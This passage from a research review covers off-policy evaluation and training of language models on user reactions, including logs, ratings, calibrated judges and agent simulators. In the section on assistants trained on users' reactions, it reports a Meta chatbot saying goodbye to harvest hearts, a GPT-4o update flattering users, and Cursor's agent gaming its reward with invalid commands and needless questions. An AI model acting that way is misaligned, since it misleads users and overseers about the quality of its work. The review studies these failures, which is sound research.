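| Doubly controlled objective | 31.11 |
| Online learning, one score per new translation | 31.78 |

Both objectives worked with informative rewards and a log of similar size, and shuffling the scores removed the gain. This suggests that the star ratings were the main problem.

This comparison is confounded because the simulated log came from the starting system and the star-rated log from the production system. The starting system probably considered many of the production system's translations unlikely, and these objectives learn little from unlikely outputs. Scoring the production system's translations against references would have separated the effect of the ratings from the effect of the system, but the study did not do this. The method was also fragile. In a similar simulation with news, the reweighted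 objective gained nothing even from computed scores, and the doubly controlled one gained 0.65 points. Still, the experts' ratings are independent evidence that the stars are a poor measure of quality, and no method can learn about quality from ratings that contain no information about it. Kreutzer and colleagues' 2020 overview cites the eBay logs as a case where noise may prevent learning completely.

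### Customers' own words as feedback

The same eBay study had more success with feedback that customers gave unintentionally. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicked a title, eBay stored the title, its translation and the query. The researchers discarded cases where the query was the same in both languages, or where more than 90% of its translated words were missing from the English title. That left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

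The researchers assumed that a good translation uses the customer's own words. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle padlock) and clicked on a translated title that contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura" (a door lock) for "lock". The title contains one of the two query words, so its query recall is 50%. In training, each word of a translation receives a reward of 1 if it matches a query word and 0 otherwise, allowing for some differences in spelling and endings. A model trained only on this reward would write titles made up entirely of query words, so the researchers also trained it to imitate the logged translations.

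| Training on the search log | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Imitation only | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Imitation and word-match reward | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Copying the production system again accounts for most of the improvement. It contributed 17 points of the 22-point rise in query recall, and the reward contributed the other 5. The reward contributed 0.13 points of the 6.1-point rise in BLEU, about 2%. But the new system's recall was higher than that of the logged translations (65.3%), which copying alone would not be expected to achieve.

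The reward worked because a query is a fragment of a reference translation, written by someone who knows what the product is called. The click only showed that the query and the title belonged together. The log did not record titles that customers saw and ignored, so the study does not show whether clicks alone indicate anything about translation quality. The higher recall also came with errors in some titles. For a set of make-up brushes, the new system learned the customers' word "brochas", but it translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution. The study did not test whether customers found products more easily.

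### What silence means

Chatbot users leave similar traces when they copy an answer, share it or complain in their next message. A copied answer was probably useful, but an answer that nobody copied may have been useful too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the chance of a copy as a product:

$$P(\text{copy} \mid x,y) = P(\text{satisfied} \mid x,y) \times P(\text{would copy if satisfied} \mid x,y)$$

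Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with both factual answers and casual conversation. Half of the satisfied users copy the factual answers, but only 5% copy the conversation, so the copying rates are 40% and 4%. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will score the conversation one-tenth as high as the factual answers.

The proposed remedy trains one network to predict satisfaction and another to predict the tendency to act. It then divides the uncopied answers among the possible explanations in proportion to their estimated probabilities. The method is unbiased if those probabilities are right, but the log alone cannot guarantee this, because any pair of predictions with the same product fits it equally well. In the reported tests, the method learned accurate reward models on three preference datasets, but the copying was simulated, so the results do not show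 how well the assumptions fit real users.

Replies contain more information than copies because users often say what was wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted such comments from two large public collections of chatbot conversations. Training on the content of the complaints, as well as on whether the user was pleased, improved a model's answers to short test questions written by researchers, but not to longer and more complex questions.

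#### Who presses the thumb

Ratings have the same problem as copies. Suppose 80% of 10,000 answers satisfy their users, one satisfied user in 100 gives a thumbs-up, and one dissatisfied user in 10 gives a thumbs-down. The operator then receives 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the ratings are positive.

If the operator knew that dissatisfied users were $k$ times as likely to respond, the correction would be simple. With $p$ as the positive share of the ratings, the true share of satisfactory answers is

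$$q = \frac{k\,p}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

With $p = 0.286$ and $k = 10$, this gives 0.8. But the operator must estimate three unknowns, the quality and the two response rates, from two counts. If only 30% of the answers were satisfactory and everyone responded a little under 3% of the time, the operator would receive the same 80 and 200 ratings.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of the ratings. This corrects for topics that attract unusually many ratings, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often than satisfied ones within a topic. In simulations that treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Every version of the method that used only vague assumptions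 about response rates was off by 22 to 33 points, and a version with prior information about those rates was off by 4 to 13.

The researchers argue that an operator can obtain this information from the feedback channel without labelling any answers. But the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down don't provide it, because each count depends on both quality and users' willingness to respond. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would be safer. The same caution applies to a deployment that Morandi and Viswanathan mention, where the positive share was 34% and the corrected quality was 83%. The 83% is an estimate that depends on the correction, so it can't confirm that the correction is accurate.

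Selective rating is less of a problem for comparing systems. If the ratio $k$ is the same for two systems, the better one still receives a higher share of positive ratings. The ranking can be wrong if one system encourages more of its satisfied users to respond, for example through a warmer tone.

### When users choose the model

Many services let users choose among several models, and the tastes that guide a user's choice can also influence the rating they give. Suppose a service offers two summarisers, Brief and Full, and has as many readers who like short summaries as readers who like long ones.

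| | Readers who like short summaries | Readers who like long summaries | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Brief | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average rating of Full | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Share who choose Brief | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The models are equally good for the readership as a whole, but in the log Brief averages 0.84 and Full 0.68, because each model's ratings come mainly from readers who like its style. In the kidney-stone example, comparing patients with stones of the same size removed the distortion. Here the operator cannot compare readers with the same taste, because the log does not record taste. Importance weighting also fails, because the correct propensity depends on the reader's unrecorded taste.

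*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes this problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The graph has five variables: the input $X$, the user's unrecorded traits $U$, the chosen model $A$, the output $M$ and the rating $Y$. The input and the model determine the output, apart from random draws, and the output influences the rating. The user's traits influence both the choice of model and the rating, which makes the log misleading, or confounded. The graph leaves out two arrows, since the traits do not influence the output once the input and the model are fixed, and the model influences the rating only through its output.

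#### A small experiment and replayed outputs

Their design combines the large log with two other sources of data. One is a small experiment in which the service assigns models at random and collects ratings. The other is a replay, in which the operator runs every candidate model on stored inputs. Replay is easy for language models because the operator can usually save the prompt and any retrieved documents, but it produces outputs without ratings.

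Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating of output $m$ for input $x$ in the experiment. The main theorem gives the value of model $a$ as

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big]$$

Random assignment makes the choice of model independent of the user's traits. Those traits do not affect the output either, so the people who rate a given output in the experiment are a fair sample of everyone who might have submitted that input. The average rating $r^*$ therefore applies to the whole population. In the example, $r^*$ is 0.6 for a summary by Brief, compared with 0.84 in the log. Replay shows how often each model writes each output, and averaging $r^*$ with those frequencies as weights gives the model's value.

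The log does not appear in the formula. The average logged rating of an output reflects the people who chose the model that wrote it, so a longer log only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The log can still help show which features of a text people tend to like, so that the experiment only has to correct the result. This reduces random error, but the experiment is what makes the comparison valid.

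The replay also mainly improves precision. For the models in the experiment, a plain average of each model's randomised ratings would already be unbiased. But with 100 ratings spread over 20 models, each average uses only five people's ratings. Scoring outputs lets a rating of one model's text inform the estimate for every model that writes similar texts.

The theorem requires several assumptions, each of which can fail in an ordinary service.

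| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users switch back to their favourite |
| Replay reproduces the deployed model, and the experiment covers its outputs | The operator did not save a document the model had retrieved |
| The same person would rate the same output alike in the log, in the experiment and after deployment | The experiment uses a different rating form |
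| The user's traits do not affect the output, given the input and model | The assistant remembers earlier conversations |
| The model affects the rating only through its output | The page displays the model's name, or one model is slower |
| The experiment's inputs are typical of those the operator cares about | Only enthusiasts take part |

The requirement about user traits restricts the method to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's personality influences each new message and therefore the later outputs. Random assignment also does not correct for selective rating. If only one user in a thousand leaves a rating, the people who rate an output in the experiment are still not a fair sample.

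#### Six ways to use the data

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six reward models on summaries of 48 news articles, with one summary per article from each of 20 systems. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and the researchers simulated four types of user who weight these qualities differently. From this data they built logs in which users favoured particular systems, and small experiments with random assignment. Each reward model then recommended a system for every unseen article. The researchers measured each model's regret, the average reward lost by following its recommendations instead of choosing the best system. They repeated this in 48 settings that varied the amount of data, the degree of confounding and the definition of the reward.

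| How the reward model uses the data | Average rank of six | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Fits log and experiment together, choosing their relative weight by cross-validation | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Fits the log only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Fits the experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Fits the log, then learns a correction from the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Fits the log, then fits the remaining error to both sources together | 4.40 | 24.0% |
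| Learns text features from the log, then fits the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The joint fit was the best overall. Using the log alone also worked well, which is more surprising because this method does not correct for confounding. The simulated confounding in this benchmark evidently did little harm to the choice between systems. This may not hold for a real log, where users' tastes may differ more.

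A few randomised ratings replaced a large number of logged ones. With the simpler definition of the reward and only 20 randomised ratings, the best method that used a log of 20,000 ratings had a regret of 0.0120, compared with 0.0140 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone reached 0.0118 and the log no longer helped. These differences are small and could be due to chance. The experiment-only method never uses the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0140 in these runs and 0.0170 in the runs with a shorter log.

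The method that learned features from the log estimated each system's average reward most accurately, although it was the worst at recommending systems for individual articles. With 20,000 logged ratings and between 100 and 800 randomised ones, its typical error was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for both the log-only method and the joint fit, and 0.084 for the experiment-only method. A doubly robust correction reduced the log-only method's error to 0.039. It made the other three methods less accurate on average, and nearly doubled the experiment-only method's error, because each system had too few randomised ratings for a stable correction.

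The best method also depended on what the reward measured. In a second benchmark, the systems were coding agents that had tried to fix software bugs. When the reward depended on the size and focus of a code change, learning features from the log gave the lowest regret in some settings. When the reward depended mainly on whether the change fixed the bug, the methods that used logged ratings directly were better, because the features did not capture success. In most settings the two best methods were nearly tied.

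All of these logs and experiments were artificial. For future work, Jin and Syrgkanis suggest pairing a naturally confounded log with a randomised trial in the same service. They also recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

### Assistants trained on users' reactions

Three companies have described training assistants on their own users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers Meta's chatbot, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains a failed update to ChatGPT. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) covers its tool for suggesting the next edit, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) covers its coding agent.

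| Assistant | Reaction | Did users judge the version in training? | Result with live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart symbol | No, a reward model fitted to logged reactions scored its answers | Hearts up by 9.7% or 28%, depending on the reward's weight |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Apparently not, since training scored newly written answers | Favourable test, then withdrawal |
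| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Yes | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor's Composer | Responses to its work | Yes, or almost | Lasting edits up 2.3%, dissatisfied replies down 3.1% |

#### Hearts at Meta

Users gave a heart to about one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues fitted a reward model to a million logged messages, chosen so that a tenth had hearts. They then used the model for off-policy evaluation by the direct method. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they averaged the predicted reward over answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates in live tests.

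This is strong evidence that a model fitted to past reactions can rank new systems, at least for this signal. The correlation does not show that the predicted rates were accurate. Also, none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. The researchers warn that other signals, such as whether users return weeks later, can be much harder to predict.

They next trained the chatbot to score well with this reward model and with separate models for helpfulness and safety. It wrote four answers to each prompt and was trained to favour the best. It therefore learned from its own answers, but all the human reactions were to answers from earlier versions. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. At a rate of one heart per thousand answers, a million answers receive only about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% increase has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

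The version with the 28% increase also had a 16% lower helpfulness score and said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of answers before this training and 2.8% afterwards, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. Logged messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because users often left one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model treated every message without a heart as a failure, so it could not distinguish good answers from answers given when users tend to react.

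#### Thumbs and flattery at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the model generates new answers during this stage of training, and these are scored with reward signals. Users could not have rated those answers, so the company presumably scored them with a reward model fitted to earlier ratings.

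OpenAI believes that the new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with several other changes to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It does not report a test of the thumbs data alone, so how much they contributed is unknown. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The live test before release could not reveal the flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions. Random assignment had made the comparison fair, so the fault was in what the reactions measured, and an on-policy estimate of the thumbs-up rate would have been just as favourable.

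#### Fresh feedback at Cursor

Cursor's suggestion tool handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the tool should show a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%.

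Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use REINFORCE-style updates, which need outputs from the current policy. They therefore release each new version to users and collect fresh reactions rather than reweighting old logs. Each step takes one and a half to two hours. Suggestions fell by 21% and the acceptance rate rose by 28%, so the number of accepted suggestions per request rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

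In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for its coding agent, Composer, with a cycle of about five hours. Developers run automatic tests on each version before release, which reduces the risk Kreutzer and colleagues saw in updating a live system from user feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

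Fresh data did not prevent the agent from exploiting gaps in the reward. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from lowering its reward. Cursor then counted invalid commands as failures. The agent also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer of them.

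## Retrospective tests on language models whose scores are already known

The surest way to check an off-policy estimate is to release the new system and collect judgements of it. Researchers can skip that step if several systems already have judgements. They hide the judgements of one system (the target), estimate its average score from the judgements of another, and compare the estimate with the hidden average. Lawrence and colleagues did this for machine translation in 2017, using BLEU scores instead of human judgements.

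Off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that the operator cannot run the target policy. Landesberg and Narayan point out that running a new language model on thousands of stored prompts now costs very little, while good judgements of its answers remain expensive. An operator can still reweight the old system's judged answers, as IPS does, but can also generate answers with the new system and have a cheap automatic judge score them. This is the direct method with the judge as its reward model. The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods.

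### Five chatbots scored by GPT-5

In December 2025, Landesberg and Narayan compared these options on 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena. The logging system was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The other four systems were an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and a system set up to give confusing, low-quality answers.

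GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. The researchers tested 13 estimators with 500 to 5,000 prompts and revealed GPT-5's scores for 5% to 100% of the prompts. The table gives averages over all these settings for seven of the estimators. The typical errors exclude the deliberately bad system.

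| Estimator | Pairs ranked correctly | Best system identified | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised IPS | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| IPS with stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, adjusted for length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |
| New answers, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| New answers, calibrated judge | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
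| New answers, calibrated judge, adjusted for length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

Five systems form ten pairs, four of which include the bad system. A method that placed the bad system last and guessed the order of the other six pairs would rank 70% of pairs correctly on average. Both versions of IPS scored below that, and self-normalised IPS did worse than guessing every pair.

The stabilised weights are smoothed to rise or fall steadily with the judge's score. Their typical error is close to the smallest in the table, but they rank the candidates no better than chance, probably because smoothing pulls every estimate towards the old system's average. The ordinary candidates all scored around 0.75, so these estimates were never far wrong for them but could not separate them.

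The doubly robust result is less informative than it looks, because the 94.1% mostly reflects how well the cheap judge scored the new answers. The usual correction compares logged judgements with a reward model's predictions. Here it compared two calibrated versions of the judge's score for the same logged answer, one fitted to all the GPT-5 scores and the other to some of them. The two versions should be nearly identical, so there was little to correct. When the researchers multiplied the same small differences by the raw weights, the share of correct pairs fell to 78%.

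#### A copy that did not match itself

The importance weights were also unreliable. The copy used the same model and instructions as the logging system, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the log, but it was only 26%.

To compute the weights, the researchers sent each finished answer back to a hosting service and requested each token's probability. They suspect that the service sometimes split the text into different tokens, that its computations were not exactly repeatable, and that rounding errors accumulated. In a 300-token answer, independent errors of about 7% in each token ratio would give the logarithm of the answer's weight an error with a standard deviation of 1.16. If these whole-answer errors are normally distributed, they reduce the effective sample size to 26%.

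For the three systems that really differed from the logging system, the effective sample size was 0.4% to 0.7%, or 20 to 35 answers out of 4,961. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of these systems, so by the coverage bound, even exact weights would have left large errors. Landesberg and Narayan could not separate the effect of inexact weights from that of poor coverage. Many operators could not have computed the weights at all, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not then offer the calculation for their chat models.

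### Calibrating a cheap judge

A judge's score of 0.8 may not correspond to a true score of 0.8. Calibration converts judge scores to the scale of true scores, using a small set of answers that have both. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose answers with judge scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have average true scores of 0.50, 0.66 and 0.62. The last two averages are in the wrong order, so the method merges the two groups and assigns 0.64 to both if they are equally large. The average across all the answers stays the same.

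The researchers fitted the curve to the old judgements of the logging system's answers and applied it to the judge's scores for the other systems, so the calibration is off-policy even though the answers are new. Their preferred version also accounts for answer length, because automatic judges tend to favour long answers. This raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 91.8% to 94.4%.

The uncalibrated judge already ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly, so calibration mattered more for the scores than for the ranking. Calibration reduced the typical error by about 70%. Without it, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Calibrated intervals were still too narrow when the researchers treated the fitted curve as exact, and contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. This rose to about 95% when the researchers refitted the curve to many random resamples of the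 data and added the judge's average remaining error on the labelled answers, as in prediction-powered inference.

With 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 scores for 5% of them, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly. It used 250 GPT-5 scores instead of the 25,000 needed for full scoring, and the total cost fell from $55 to about $4.

However, these figures measure how well one OpenAI model predicts another. The two may have similar preferences, and GPT-5 is probably more consistent than human raters. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted individual human votes only weakly, so an operator who wants to predict human ratings will probably need more than 250 of them.

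#### When the old system was worse

A calibration curve also depends on how good the labelled answers were. If most of them were bad, a middling judge score usually belonged to a bad answer, so the curve maps that score to a low value. The same score may indicate a better answer when it comes from a system whose answers are mostly good.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect in a separate experiment with 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. The first answer had won in about half of the pairs. They compared calibration with the method that estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Calibration was far more accurate when the labelled pairs were typical of the rest. But its estimate was 0.14 too low when the first answer had won only 30% of the labelled pairs, and 0.14 too high when it had won 70%. The other method's bias averaged less than 0.007.

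Operators usually replace a system with a better one, so with old logs the calibrated judge will tend to underrate the replacement. The main benchmark did not test this well, because every candidate except the bad system scored about as high as the logging system.

#### Testing the calibration on the new system

The operator can check a calibration by having people judge a small sample of the new system's answers. If $f(s)$ is the calibrated value of judge score $s$, the quantity of interest is the mean residual

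$$\Delta_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r - f(s)\big]$$

$\Delta_\pi$ is the true value minus the estimated one, so the estimate is unbiased exactly when $\Delta_\pi = 0$. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 judgements per system. If the average residual differs significantly from zero, they advise fitting a new curve for that system or not reporting a score for it.

In the benchmark, the copy, the larger model and the model with different instructions all passed. The deliberately bad system failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge had overrated it by nearly a third of the scale. The bad system still ranked below the others. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 0.065 even after calibration.

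Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a hundred judgements give a standard error of 0.02. The test would easily detect an error of 0.31 but would usually miss one of 0.02, which may be the whole difference between two good systems. The four tests would also need 200 to 800 extra judgements, possibly more than the 250 used for calibration, and the $4 cost does not include them.

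A calibration also loses accuracy when the task changes. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) transferred calibrations between seven benchmarks with five-point human ratings and measured how far the predicted distributions of ratings were from the real ones. The transferred calibrations were better than the raw judge but much worse than calibrations fitted to the new benchmark. The error of the paper's own method was 0.850 after transfer and 0.473 when trained on the new benchmark. Fitting a calibration to a new benchmark need not take many labels, since one of the simpler methods came within 0.011 of its best result with 100.

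According to *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), a new judge's scores are not comparable with scores from people or earlier judges. The paper recommends keeping a fixed set of conversations with human scores, running each new judge on it, and rescaling the judge's scores to the same mean and standard deviation.

### Borrowing judgements from similar answers

A calibration curve treats all answers with the same judge score alike. Xiang and colleagues instead correct each new answer according to the judge's errors on old answers with a similar meaning. They first convert every prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then choose weights $w_i$ for the $n$ logged answers so that the weighted log resembles the $N$ new answers as closely as possible:

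$$\min_{w,\,\Gamma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Gamma_{ij}\,\lVert e_i - \tilde e_j\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{j}\Gamma_{ij} = w_i,\ \ \sum_i \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{N},\ \ \Gamma_{ij}\ge 0$$

Here $e_i$ and $\tilde e_j$ are the embeddings of logged and new answers. This is an optimal transport problem, in which $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight moved between logged answer $i$ and new answer $j$, and the aim is to minimize the total of weight times distance. Because the weights on the logged answers are free, the exact solution assigns each new answer's share, $1/N$, to the nearest logged answer. In practice, the researchers add a smoothing term that spreads each share over several neighbours.

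The estimate is the judge's average score for the new answers plus a weighted correction:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, suppose the new system writes A twice, B three times and C five times. If the log contains all three, each new output matches an identical logged one. The weights of A, B and C are then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, however often each appears in the log, and the estimate is 0.71, the true value. If the log lacks C, the estimate is 0.66 when B is the closest output to C in meaning and 0.61 when A is, whereas the uncorrected estimate was 0.68. The method therefore needs no propensities, but it cannot supply judgements of a kind of answer that the log lacks.

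Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as both samples grow, under two main assumptions. The embeddings of the new answers must lie within the region that the old system's answers cover, and the judge's error must change gradually with the embedding. The second assumption is doubtful for sentences such as "The train is cancelled" and "The train is not cancelled", which may have similar embeddings even if the judge is right about only one of them. Neither assumption matters if the judge is accurate on every answer. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the correction cannot exceed the judge's largest error.

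The error bound guarantees only very slow improvement as the number of judgements, $n$, grows. One part of the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. The researchers estimate $d_0$ at 24 for Chatbot Arena and 29 for RewardBench 2. With 24 dimensions, halving this part of the bound takes $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many judgements. The measured error fell much faster. On one RewardBench 2 target, doubling the number of judgements from 800 to 1,600 reduced the error from 9.9 to 6.6 percentage points.

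#### Errors on Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2

These tests used human preferences, unlike the GPT-5 benchmark. A system's value was its win rate against a pool of other models. On Chatbot Arena, the log contained comparisons involving Koala-13B, a weak early chatbot. The targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On RewardBench 2, the log came from one Llama and two Qwen models, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of answers from Claude and from people. Five language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, served as judges. The table shows average errors in percentage points when the judges decided by majority vote, with each target's true win rate in the heading.

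| Estimator | GPT-4 (75.5%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (60.7%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84.3%) | Claude and people (87.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| PPI++ | 36.5 | 23.4 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12.4 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| Optimal transport | 2.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 | 16.4 |

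Optimal transport had the smallest error for every target. It was less accurate on RewardBench 2, where the log covered the targets poorly. The typical distance from a new answer to the nearest logged one there was nearly six times the distance to the nearest other new answer, while on Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge, is not quite fair because human judgements corrected only the small judges.

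PPI++ did much worse than the simpler prediction-powered inference on Chatbot Arena. PPI++ has an adjustable coefficient that reduces the judge's influence when the judge predicts the logged judgements poorly. When the coefficient is near zero, the estimate is close to the old system's average. This is safe if both samples come from the same system, but the estimate is too low if the new system is much better.

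The IPS and doubly robust results use estimated importance weights because token probabilities were unavailable. Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two systems' answers apart and converted its predictions into weights. With equally many answers from each system, an answer with a predicted 80% probability of coming from the new system has a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Any error in the classifier's predictions becomes an error in the weights. In a numerical simulation with exact weights, optimal transport had about a quarter of the error of IPS when the policies differed moderately. But the researchers gave optimal transport a representation containing only the features that determined the reward, which nobody has with real text.

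The advantage of optimal transport also depended on how the text was represented and how the judges' verdicts were combined. When word counts replaced the embeddings and the judges voted by majority, the doubly robust estimator had a smaller error for GPT-4 than optimal transport, 10.5 points against 11.4. Compressing the embeddings to 64 numbers instead of 128 raised the optimal transport error for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.3 points to 10.6, almost the same as for prediction-powered inference. The ten repetitions do not show how much the results would vary with a new log, because each drew 1,600 comparisons from the same pool of 1,615. The smallest errors are also within the uncertainty of the true win rates, which have standard errors of about 1.4 points.

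#### Why the two benchmarks disagree

On the GPT-5 benchmark, a weighted correction from the log did not improve the calibrated judge's estimates, while on the human preferences it removed much of the judges' error. One reason is that Landesberg and Narayan had already used the old judgements to calibrate their judge, which brought its average error close to zero for every system except the bad one. The small judges in the other study were not calibrated, and before any correction their majority vote missed the mixed target's win rate by 29.6 points. The systems in that study also differed more, since GPT-4 is much less like Koala than one recent Llama model is like another.

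The two studies largely agree about importance weighting. In the main tests on human preferences, the doubly robust estimator with classifier weights was at most 2.6 points better or worse than prediction-powered inference, which uses equal weights. It did much better in one word-count test, where its error for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 3.6 points, compared with 10.8 for prediction-powered inference. Neither study compares a calibrated judge with optimal transport on the same answers, although both methods use the same data. That comparison would be most useful when the log comes from a system much weaker than its replacement, because the calibrated judge would tend to underrate the replacement and optimal transport would have few similar answers to use.

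### Agents that act over many steps

Fresh outputs can be expensive to collect when the language model is an agent, meaning that it carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a shop, opening a product page and buying something. A new agent may click on something no earlier agent clicked, in which case the operator has no record of what the website would have shown. Running the new agent on the real site costs money and may have irreversible effects.

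*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) learns a simulator from logged episodes. The agent chooses an action, the simulator predicts what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the episode ends. The simulator predicts a compressed version of the whole next page at once, starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, it also shifts the prediction towards pages that lead to actions the new agent is likely to take. Another part of the network predicts the reward, and the average over many simulated episodes is the new agent's estimated value.

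The researchers tested the method on text-based question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. Each log contained 256 to 744 episodes from other agents. To create target agents of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then ran every version in the real environment and compared the true and estimated rankings. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 out of a possible 1 over six tests. The best conventional estimator, self-normalised IPS, averaged 0.48, and the researchers attribute its high scores to ties between weights too small for the computer to represent.

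The ranking was easy to predict, however, because an agent that acts at random more often usually does worse. According to the published success rates, ranking the versions by their share of random actions would have given a correlation of at least 0.9 in each of the five tests with a single agent, and 0.95 on average, compared with the simulator's average of 0.82. One of the competing methods originally scored about 0.9 in every test because its formula lowered the estimate as randomness increased. The researchers removed that shortcut, but a method can still score well by following the same pattern.

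The estimated levels were also far from the truth, as in this test on household tasks:

| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 15.3% | 9.7% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulator's estimate | 55.4% | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% |

An operator who relied on the simulator would expect an agent that acts entirely at random to succeed more than half the time. The estimates also differ so little that chance can change their order. With another household agent, the rank correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 over five random seeds. Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulator to select candidates, then testing the best in the real environment.

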